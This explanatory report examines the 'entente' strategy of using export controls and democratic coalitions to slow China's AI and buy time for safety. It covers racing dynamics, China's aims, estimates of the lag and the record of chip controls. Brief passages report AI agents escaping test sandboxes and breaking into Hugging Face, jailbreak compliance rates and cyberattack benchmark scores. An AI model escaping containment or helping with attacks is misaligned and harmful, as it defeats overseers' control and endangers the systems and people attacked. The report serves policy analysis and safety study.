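# Slowing rivals and building coalitions to buy time for AI safety

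## What the strategy is and where it came from

The entente strategy is a proposal for managing the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. A coalition of democracies, led by the United States, would gain a lead in AI, deny rivals the inputs they need to catch up, and then set terms for everyone else. Its advocates mainly have China in mind as the rival. Many of them also hope the lead will give developers more time for safety work, since a developer with no close competitor can stop and check whether its systems are safe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the best-known statement of the strategy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a fuller policy version in May 2026.

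### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers need compute, the computing power that advanced chips supply, to train these models on very large amounts of data and to serve them to customers. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI, because capability has risen with it for more than a decade and researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In this debate, a lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability.

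Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) complains that most research called alignment only aims to train models not to say harmful things. A model trained that way could still escape its developers' control, so it matters which kind of alignment a government thinks it is buying time for.

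Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" much more loosely, for AI in general.) The fullest argument that it would decide the balance of power comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who might make a century of military progress in under a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years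 on superintelligence could give as large an advantage, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors might find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage its launchers. If AI systems speed up AI research enough, a process he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

Much of this is conjecture. The 1991 Gulf War coalition already had its better weapons in the field, with crews trained to use them. Whoever leads in AI would still have to turn that lead into factories, sensors and working drones, and Aschenbrenner grants that many frictions could slow this down.

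### The chain of claims

Someone who wants to use a lead to make AI safer has to believe five things:

1. A close race makes developers careless.
2. A coalition can slow its rivals.
3. It can hold the resulting lead for long enough to matter.
4. The leader will spend that lead on safety.
5. Rivals will not answer with war.

The theoretical argument that racing encourages carelessness is older than the strategy. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each able to finish sooner by skimping on precautions. At the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice alone, extra teams and extra enmity between them can both raise the danger of a disaster, especially where risk-taking counts for more than skill. To the researchers' surprise, teams in the model also run greater risks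 when they know more about each other. These results give the entente strategy mixed support. A coalition that knocks a rival out of the race reduces the number of teams, but a failed attempt leaves that number unchanged and increases the enmity among them.

Anthropic makes the practical argument that, with Chinese models close behind, companies would feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling back. Its evidence is mostly about Chinese laboratories. As of 2025, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation. A US government center also sent models plainly malicious requests, using a well-known jailbreaking technique. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, while American reference models complied with 8%. Those figures are a reason to worry about careless Chinese developers, but they are not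 evidence that American developers grow more careful as their lead widens, which the strategy requires.

Obstruction is any measure meant to slow another country's AI development. The main measure so far is export controls, which ban selling a good or technology abroad or require a license to do so. Developers can get around controls on chips by smuggling chips or by remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centers. They can also make up for missing chips by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the frontier to these methods and to China's talented researchers. It infers that governments could widen the gap by blocking those methods.

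Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and better models help build their successors. Aschenbrenner is less confident that the lead will last. He expected China to be able to build large computing clusters of its own, and he warned that a spy could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call. Someone who copied a finished model would not need those ideas.

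A company or country that leads in AI doesn't have to use its lead for safety. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, costs money and reduces market share. A company might prefer to sell its next model sooner, and a defense ministry might prefer to put that model to military use.

Obstruction could lead to war by setting off a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The most extreme response is preventive attack, which a state launches now because it expects to be weaker later. Aschenbrenner foresees a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI clusters before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead. The more decisive a lead seems, the more reason a state has to seek it and the more reason its rival has to strike before it is too late. Some strategists would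 use the fear of such attacks as a deterrent. The Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* introduces a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who call their version of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back because rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

The argument works only if all five claims are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The real probabilities are unknown and the claims are surely not independent, but a person can find each claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

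### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a level of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. According to a reader's 2020 summary of the book, the core of the fifth chapter is that if one machine reached strong superintelligence months before the next, it might have time to suppress its competitors and establish a "singleton", a single power with no challengers. Bostrom was asking what a frontrunner could do, not whether a government should try to become one.

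Policy analysts approached the subject through the supply chain for chips. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that the United States and allied democracies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips, because controlling production could let them ensure that AI is developed safely and ethically. However, controlling who has chips does not by itself make anyone's AI safe.

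In 2024, Aschenbrenner explained what the lead is for. He wanted the democracies to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years so that they could "cash in" part of it when safety required. They might, for example, pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their compute from building stronger systems to alignment research. A two-month lead would leave them no margin. He thought an early treaty fanciful because a country that secretly broke it could gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He instead proposed a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. The offer was also meant to head off a last-ditch attack.

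Amodei's version followed in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the passage that Tegmark quotes at length, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It would combine the threat of military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. The model for the offer is Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. Over time, the countries that held out would be isolated and better off accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. The passage is about power and democracy and does not discuss alignment.

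He connected the two in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said the United States had to stay ahead of China because authoritarian governments would use powerful AI badly and because a close contest creates a racing dynamic. But it also had to guard against the dangers of the systems "we ourselves build". He added that the attempt might be futile.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared the strategy with its alternatives. His Plan A is an international agreement, and his Plan B is for the United States to secure a lead and use it to reduce the risk. People who accept this distinction disagree about the order. Some would negotiate first and, if refused, impose export controls openly in response, much as Western governments tied sanctions on Russia to its attack on Ukraine. They fear that imposing controls beforehand would spoil the talks. Others reply that advisers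 and campaigners don't get to choose the order. They think that Plan B is more likely to happen, that export controls would help it, and that dropping the controls unilaterally would do little to bring about Plan A.

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 put a number on the ambition. American models were then, on uncertain estimates, at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States and its allies tightened chip controls and stopped large-scale distillation, the company wrote, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It described two versions of 2028:

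| | Governments act | Governments do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap in capability** | 12 to 24 months and growing; China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030 | A few months |
| **Chinese access to American technology** | Enforcement increasingly frustrates smuggling and remote access | Distillation, overseas data centers and looser controls keep Chinese labs close |
| **World market** | American AI dominates outside a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap, "good enough" Chinese systems spread, especially in poorer countries |
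| **Security** | Better cyber defense; the American advantage deters aggression | China's AI-equipped hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries |
| **Who sets the rules** | Democracies, with leverage to bring Beijing into cooperation | Authoritarian governments have a large say |

These scenarios illustrate what Anthropic expects, but it gives no probabilities for them. Nobody slows down in the good one. The lead brings "breathing room" for setting rules and norms, but it is still growing in 2028, and no developer follows Aschenbrenner's proposal to give up part of it for alignment work. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and expects an ongoing contest. That may well be right, but it leaves no obvious point at which the leader can feel secure enough to give up some of its lead.

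Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, partly filled the gap. He restated the coalition plan, in which members would share chips among themselves, defend each other and renounce AI-powered repression. He also called for binding domestic rules that would require outside testing of the largest models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and would let the government block models that fail.

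### Two motives that can pull apart

Advocates usually want to avoid two disasters. One is authoritarian dominance, in which a government such as China's uses AI to overpower other countries and make its own rule permanent. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and nobody can stop it. Denying chips to a reckless authoritarian rival may help prevent both, so the two motives are easy to combine at first, but they call for different choices once the coalition has a lead.

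People who mainly fear authoritarian dominance will want to extend the American lead and deploy new systems in the military quickly. To them, a Chinese superintelligence that obeyed Beijing perfectly would be close to the worst outcome, so even sharing alignment techniques with Chinese researchers looks dangerous. People who mainly fear loss of control think an unaligned American system is as bad as an unaligned Chinese one. They will want whoever is ahead to slow down, will gladly share alignment techniques, and may accept a smaller American advantage in exchange for a mutual halt.

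How much weight each fear deserves depends on the odds of keeping control at all, because a dictator can only rule through AI that obeys:

P(authoritarian dominance) = P(control holds) × P(authoritarian dominance, given that control holds)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of authoritarian dominance if control holds is 50%. If control has a 90% chance of holding, the overall chance of authoritarian dominance is 45% and the chance of losing control is 10%, so the race with China looks like the main problem. If control has only a 20% chance of holding, authoritarian dominance falls to 10% and loss of control rises to 80%, so winning the race achieves very little. Two people who agree entirely about the Chinese government could therefore favor opposite policies because they disagree about whether control will hold.

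A writer in Current Affairs criticizes the democratic motive, calling Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic and objecting to handing such power to the American military under its present leadership. Amodei does worry about abuse by democratic governments and proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, but a government with an overwhelming lead might not keep to such limits.

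### Rival strategies and commercial interests

There are at least four alternatives. Supporters of an international halt want the United States and China to lead an agreement that caps the scale of AI training and verifies the caps by tracking chips. Others openly want to win the race. President Trump has declared that America will win, a pledge that *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes in order to oppose it. A third group would make China a serious offer of cooperation before trying to slow it down. A fourth would adopt safety rules at home without waiting for other countries. Tegmark, who calls the entente strategy a suicide race, prefers this last approach. Each country would set binding standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, keep uncontrollable AI off its own market, and harmonize its standards with those of other countries afterwards.

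Some of the entente strategy's most prominent advocates stand to make money from it. Anthropic asks governments to restrict Chinese competitors' access to chips, make clear that distilling American models is illegal, and promote American AI abroad. Each of these would help a company that sells American AI. Aschenbrenner went on to found an AI investment fund managing more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Tegmark notes that the tobacco and oil industries also produced creative arguments against regulation. The comparison only partly fits Anthropic, because Amodei is asking for regulation that could block his own company's products. Chinese officials and state media have interests too, and Anthropic suspects that they call export controls futile to influence American policy. An interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for independent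 evidence where Anthropic is both the advocate and the main source of evidence, especially on the size of the American lead and how much of it export controls explain.

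## Judging the rival's aims and measuring the lead

Before a coalition tries to slow China down, it needs to check whether China is racing toward superintelligence and how far behind China is. If China isn't racing, obstruction could provoke it to start. If China is only a few months behind, the coalition has little time to spend on safety.

### Whether China is racing

People who say that China is racing may mean that its government wants a world-leading AI industry, that its companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work), or that its government is pursuing superintelligence in order to dominate other countries. There is good evidence that the government wants a leading industry and that the companies want AGI, but much less that the government is pursuing superintelligence.

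China has stated its industrial ambitions in AI openly. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. A year later Xi Jinping described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition, as the historian Harold James recalls in *人工智能大赌局*. In January 2026 Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" approach to technology but warned provincial governments against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that in September a top official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. But that money supports a whole chip industry, and a government might spend it without considering superintelligence at all.

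Chinese companies are more explicit about where they are heading. In a speech quoted in AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "a brand-new starting point" on the way to superintelligence. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improving AI as a very plain idea. jacquesthibs (2026) collected both remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*, and his impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. They also have much less to spend than American ones. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

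Chinese officials have recently begun to talk about superintelligence too, but this is weak evidence of a race. Some of it is only a change of vocabulary. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article did not call for slowing down. A government that accepted its warning might decide either to avoid superintelligence or to build it first.

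Beijing's plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ initiative of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan for 2026–30, Beijing does promise to explore paths toward AGI, but the plan puts AI alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 6G, as Business Standard's *Beyond AI* notes.

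Some Chinese commentators think the country has gone too far in this direction. According to a comparison that spread online in October 2026, 55% of China's AI use, measured in the units of text that models process, went to short dramas and video generation, while 58% of American use went to programming, research and business automation. Critics said China had once again turned gunpowder into fireworks. *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, replied that an emphasis on applications is China's strength and that AI competition is a marathon, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】人民日報：警惕「中國AI跑偏論」，中國AI前景光明* (2026).

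Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, makes the strongest case against the claim that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. He concludes that this idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He and three co-authors then traced how American companies used the idea, and one of the four summarized their findings for Transformer. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required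 safety testing said the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, in support of proposals ranging from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

The people spreading the story had reasons to exaggerate, but it could still be true. China's own conduct is better evidence, and on the whole it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. Rendall and colleagues observe that it also has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". But their evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public, and a secret program would be designed not to show there.

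It is harder to tell why China isn't racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which is to spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models a year or two behind in the meantime, and win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons first. The post argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since a year's delay would otherwise terrify them. But the strategy may also be a response to shortages. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips and so little capital.

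The two explanations have opposite implications for policy. If Chinese leaders don't want to race, strict export controls may lead them to decide they must. If they would race but lack the chips, the controls may be why they look relaxed, and lifting the controls could start the race. Current behavior fits both explanations, so a coalition should watch for changes that would be hard to explain as industrial policy, such as Beijing pooling compute in one project or placing its best researchers under secrecy rules.

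### How careful Chinese developers are

A careless developer can be dangerous even if it isn't racing, because a system that escapes control may do harm far from the country that built it. Anthropic's evidence of Chinese carelessness includes the figure that only 3 of 13 laboratories had published any safety evaluations. None of the 13 had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures count only publications, so a laboratory that tested its models and kept the results private would look the same as one that ran no tests.

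The other figure, 94% compliance with malicious requests against 8% for American models, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing center. The gap is a large difference in how easily a criminal could misuse the models, but it concerns one jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) and one DeepSeek model from 2025, R1-0528. It doesn't measure how carefully DeepSeek guards against losing control of its own systems.

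Later models from Moonshot, a Beijing company, have not done much better on misuse. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than American frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its successor, Kimi K3, in July, the model helped to develop software exploits and carry out cyberattacks without objection. Moonshot publishes its models as open weights, so anyone can download them and remove any safeguards, while American companies keep most of their best models on their own servers.

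American companies have little basis for claiming a better record on loss of control than Chinese ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a UK AISI testing sandbox in August, but a month earlier OpenAI's agents had escaped their own test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes both incidents. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model because the more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. In September, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, considers this claim more asserted than demonstrated. The July break-in makes it hard to accept that US companies are carefully preventing these risks.

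The Chinese government has also written more about these risks than the US government has. Its cyberspace regulator included loss of control in its AI safety framework in September 2024. The 2025 version described a sudden leap in intelligence after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2026 update added that AI is increasingly capable of deception, Mint reports. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. Developers may commission outside safety assessments, though The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. President Trump said in September that the United States needs only a strong president, and he called AI executives' requests for regulation a hoax, according to The Straits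 Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

China's written AI rules don't guarantee that its laboratories are careful, and Beijing also uses them to make chatbots repeat the Communist Party's positions. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, counts threats to party rule among the risks of AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that Chinese researchers lack the American habit of evaluating a model's effects on society. She also thinks that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. But some Chinese scientists want much more caution. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should come before speed.

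Overall, Chinese laboratories publish less about safety and do less to prevent misuse than American ones, but the Chinese government regulates AI more than the US government does. We can't infer from this which country's developers would behave better when close to building superintelligence, because no one has been in that position.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the American lead in models fall between three and eight months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the British government's estimate. Analysts in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) and the AI blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3* also give estimates for Kimi K3.

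| Who made the estimate | Chinese models judged | Lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House adviser, 2025 | Chinese models in general | 3 to 6 months | The Straits Times |
| US Commerce Department, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | The Straits Times |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| A blogger, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |
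| Analysts, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Could shrink to "weeks" | Shen |

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many standard tests into one capability index, so it can compare models that were given different tests. In October 2025, Epoch found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on this index by about three months on average. According to thezvi, an early, unofficial score put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that is right, K3 continued China's earlier progress, despite the alarm in Silicon Valley.

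A single index hides how uneven the models are. In July, Kimi K3 ranked first for website code in a comparison based on people's preferences, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which some American models scored close to 90%. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports both results. Moonshot's launch material placed K3 first or second in most coding tests, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

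The two AI institutes found a wide gap between American and Chinese models in cyberattack skills, which matter more to governments than website design. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, to measure how close each model came to a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and the older Chinese model GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 17 and GLM-5.2 11, though K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. The Decoder thinks these results fit UK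 AISI's estimate of four to seven months. If so, a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

There are also several reasons why an estimate in months may mislead:

- **Looking backward.** UK AISI asks how long ago American companies released models as good as today's Chinese ones. A coalition needs to know how long China will take to match today's American ones. Suppose that China is 6 points behind on some index, while the United States gains 12 points a year and China gains 8. Looking backward, the lag is six months, but China will need nine months to make up the 6 points.
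- **Unreleased models.** The tests compare models that evaluators can obtain. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners at first, so a comparison of public models would have made the American lead look too small. On the other side, Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves, in which case tests of open-weight models will miss the strongest Chinese work.
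- **Flattering tests.** Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work, thezvi thinks, partly because Moonshot reported scores at maximum effort, with the model typically using far more text to reach its answers than its American rivals did.
- **Faster progress.** K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now", as thezvi puts it. If AI progress doubles in speed, a lag of six months covers as much new capability as a year's lag did before.

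The people who estimate the lead often have a stake in the answer too. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in August that he wouldn't be surprised if China began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. His company's business depends on open-weight models, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Sacks took K3's success as proof that the United States must keep regulation light. Researchers at China's top laboratories have less reason to talk down their own work, and they told Mint that they still trail the Americans by months or more. All the tests of K3 date from July, before the autumn's American releases, so they may understate the current American lead.

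Bauschard would drop the general ranking and ask which specific advantage changes what one country can do to another. The ability to break into weapons systems that the other side can't defend would matter a great deal, however the two countries ranked overall. For a coalition that wants time for safety work, the most useful comparison would probably be how well each country can automate AI research, because that ability could widen or close every other gap.

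### Converting compute into time

Compute gives a much longer estimate of the lead. Astral Codex Ten puts the total American stock at about ten times China's and converts this into a lead of one to two years. The conversion works as follows. Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor *g* each year, and that the leader has *R* times as much as the rival. If the rival's compute grows at the same rate, it reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where

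*g*^*t* = *R*, so *t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

With a tenfold advantage and fivefold growth each year, *t* = ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.30 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years (17 months). The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. If the rival could only triple its compute each year, it would need about 2.1 years.

The same formula can convert an observed lag into a compute ratio. With compute growing fivefold a year, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to a ratio of only 1.7 to 2.9. Chinese laboratories therefore perform as though the United States had two or three times their compute, rather than ten times.

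Part of the difference comes from comparing national totals of compute, when a single model depends on the compute that one laboratory can put into it. The national totals include chips that serve customers, and several American companies divide the rest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a count that thezvi places at the upper end of the possible sizes for Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic doesn't publish those sizes, but the comparison suggests that a Chinese laboratory can still build a model about as big as some leading American ones.

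Followers also have an easier job than leaders. Chinese laboratories can skip many of the experiments that American companies ran, because new methods quickly spread between the two countries or get stolen. Distillation lets them learn from finished American models, and smuggled or rented chips give them more compute than official imports suggest. They may also be getting more efficient. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of added compute and data as its predecessor, Kimi K2. That claim doesn't compare K3 with American models, however, and Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek or Kimi K2 used compute more efficiently than American models.

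Anthropic cites a study which estimates that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a lead of about 18 months, in the middle of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. But for the lead in models to be that long, it would have to match the lead in compute much more closely than it does now. Governments might be able to reduce smuggling and distillation, but they can't do much about published research or a Chinese company's decision to put most of its chips into one large model. If research and chip allocation account for most of the difference between the two leads, the lead in models will stay well short of 18 months even with perfect enforcement.

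### What mistakes would cost

Overestimating the lead could be disastrous for a coalition that planned to use it up. Suppose American officials trust the compute figure, believe they are 17 months ahead and pause for a year. If the real lead is six months and China keeps going at the same speed, China will end the year six months ahead. China might slow down too, since it would have no new American models to copy, but a government could hardly count on that. Underestimating the lead is harmful in a less obvious way, because officials who think China is only weeks behind will refuse a pause that the real lead would have allowed.

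Wrongly assuming that a rival is racing can push it to race. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication Transformer that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that month complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A coalition could also make the opposite mistake. If it took China's talk of using AI in factories and hospitals at face value, it might notice a secret superintelligence project only after losing its lead.

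The United States has misjudged a rival in this way before. In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force analysts warned of a "missile gap", predicting that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was ahead, but the United States continued a large missile build-up. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in the technology industry's lobbying. They compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

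The comparison is imperfect because few people today claim that China is already ahead. The dispute is more about what China wants and how quickly it is catching up. AI is also harder to measure than missiles. American satellites could photograph launch sites, but they can't show what a model kept on a company's own servers is able to do. British and American evaluators can now download the best Chinese open-weight models and test them directly. If Chinese laboratories stop publishing them, both governments will have to rely much more on spies, leaks and the companies' own claims.

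## Restricting chips and chipmaking machines

A coalition could try to slow a rival by denying it data, researchers, ideas, electricity or chips. Only chips offer much hope. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in the other four. (McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and wants the controls on chips kept.) Chips are also easier to block than ideas because they must be physically shipped, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model.

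### Why so few companies can make them

The main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, a piece of silicon that does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed it data. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes their logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the memory. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A handful of companies could therefore cut off the supply, provided their governments agree.

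Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei, and CXMT is the country's largest memory maker. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints a single layer in several passes, which is slow and costly. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

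Huawei can't make up the difference simply by using bigger dies, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

share = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *A* is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip, of which 70% come out working. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two logic dies in its main AI chip from about 665 mm² each in 2025 to about 400 mm² in 2026. At that defect rate, the change would double the share that works, from 18% to 35%, but each die then does less.

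### How a control works

Officials begin by setting a performance threshold. McGuire explains that the American rules use two measures, total processing performance (roughly how many calculations a chip can do per second) and memory bandwidth (how much data can move on and off the chip per second). Training a model takes a lot of both. Running a finished model often depends more on bandwidth, so a limit on processing alone would still let a rival buy chips that are good at running models for customers.

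Anyone who wants to sell a chip above the threshold to China must apply for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS can review applications case by case or with a presumption of denial, which amounts to a ban with exceptions. It also has to decide whether the buyer is who it claims to be and will keep the chips. The seller's compliance staff are supposed to check this too, and both they and BIS may inspect the buyer's premises.

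These steps fail in different ways. With a fixed threshold, chip designers know how good a product they may still sell, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just under it. License decisions depend on current politics. Checks on buyers depend on a few inspectors who may be thousands of miles from where the chips end up.

Controls on machines take longer to work than controls on chips but are harder to evade. A developer needs new chips every year to keep up, so a chip ban can hurt it within months, but smugglers can hide chips among ordinary servers. A lithography machine fills a room and needs its maker's engineers to install and service it. Banning such machines limits what a rival's factories can make for years. But a ban on new sales doesn't affect machines already installed, so Anthropic wants governments to close the remaining loopholes on DUV machines and their maintenance.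 HBM falls between the two, since smugglers can carry it like chips but only a few factories can make it.

### The record since 2022

| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's A100 (from 2020) or better, and of many machines for making advanced chips | Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections between chips |
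| October 2023 | Rewrote the thresholds to catch those versions and covered more countries | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Added HBM and more machines | Chinese companies had already stockpiled memory |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", which would have capped chip sales to most of the world | The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect |
| April to August 2025 | Stopped H20 sales, then agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying |
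| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers | BIS published the rule in January 2026 |

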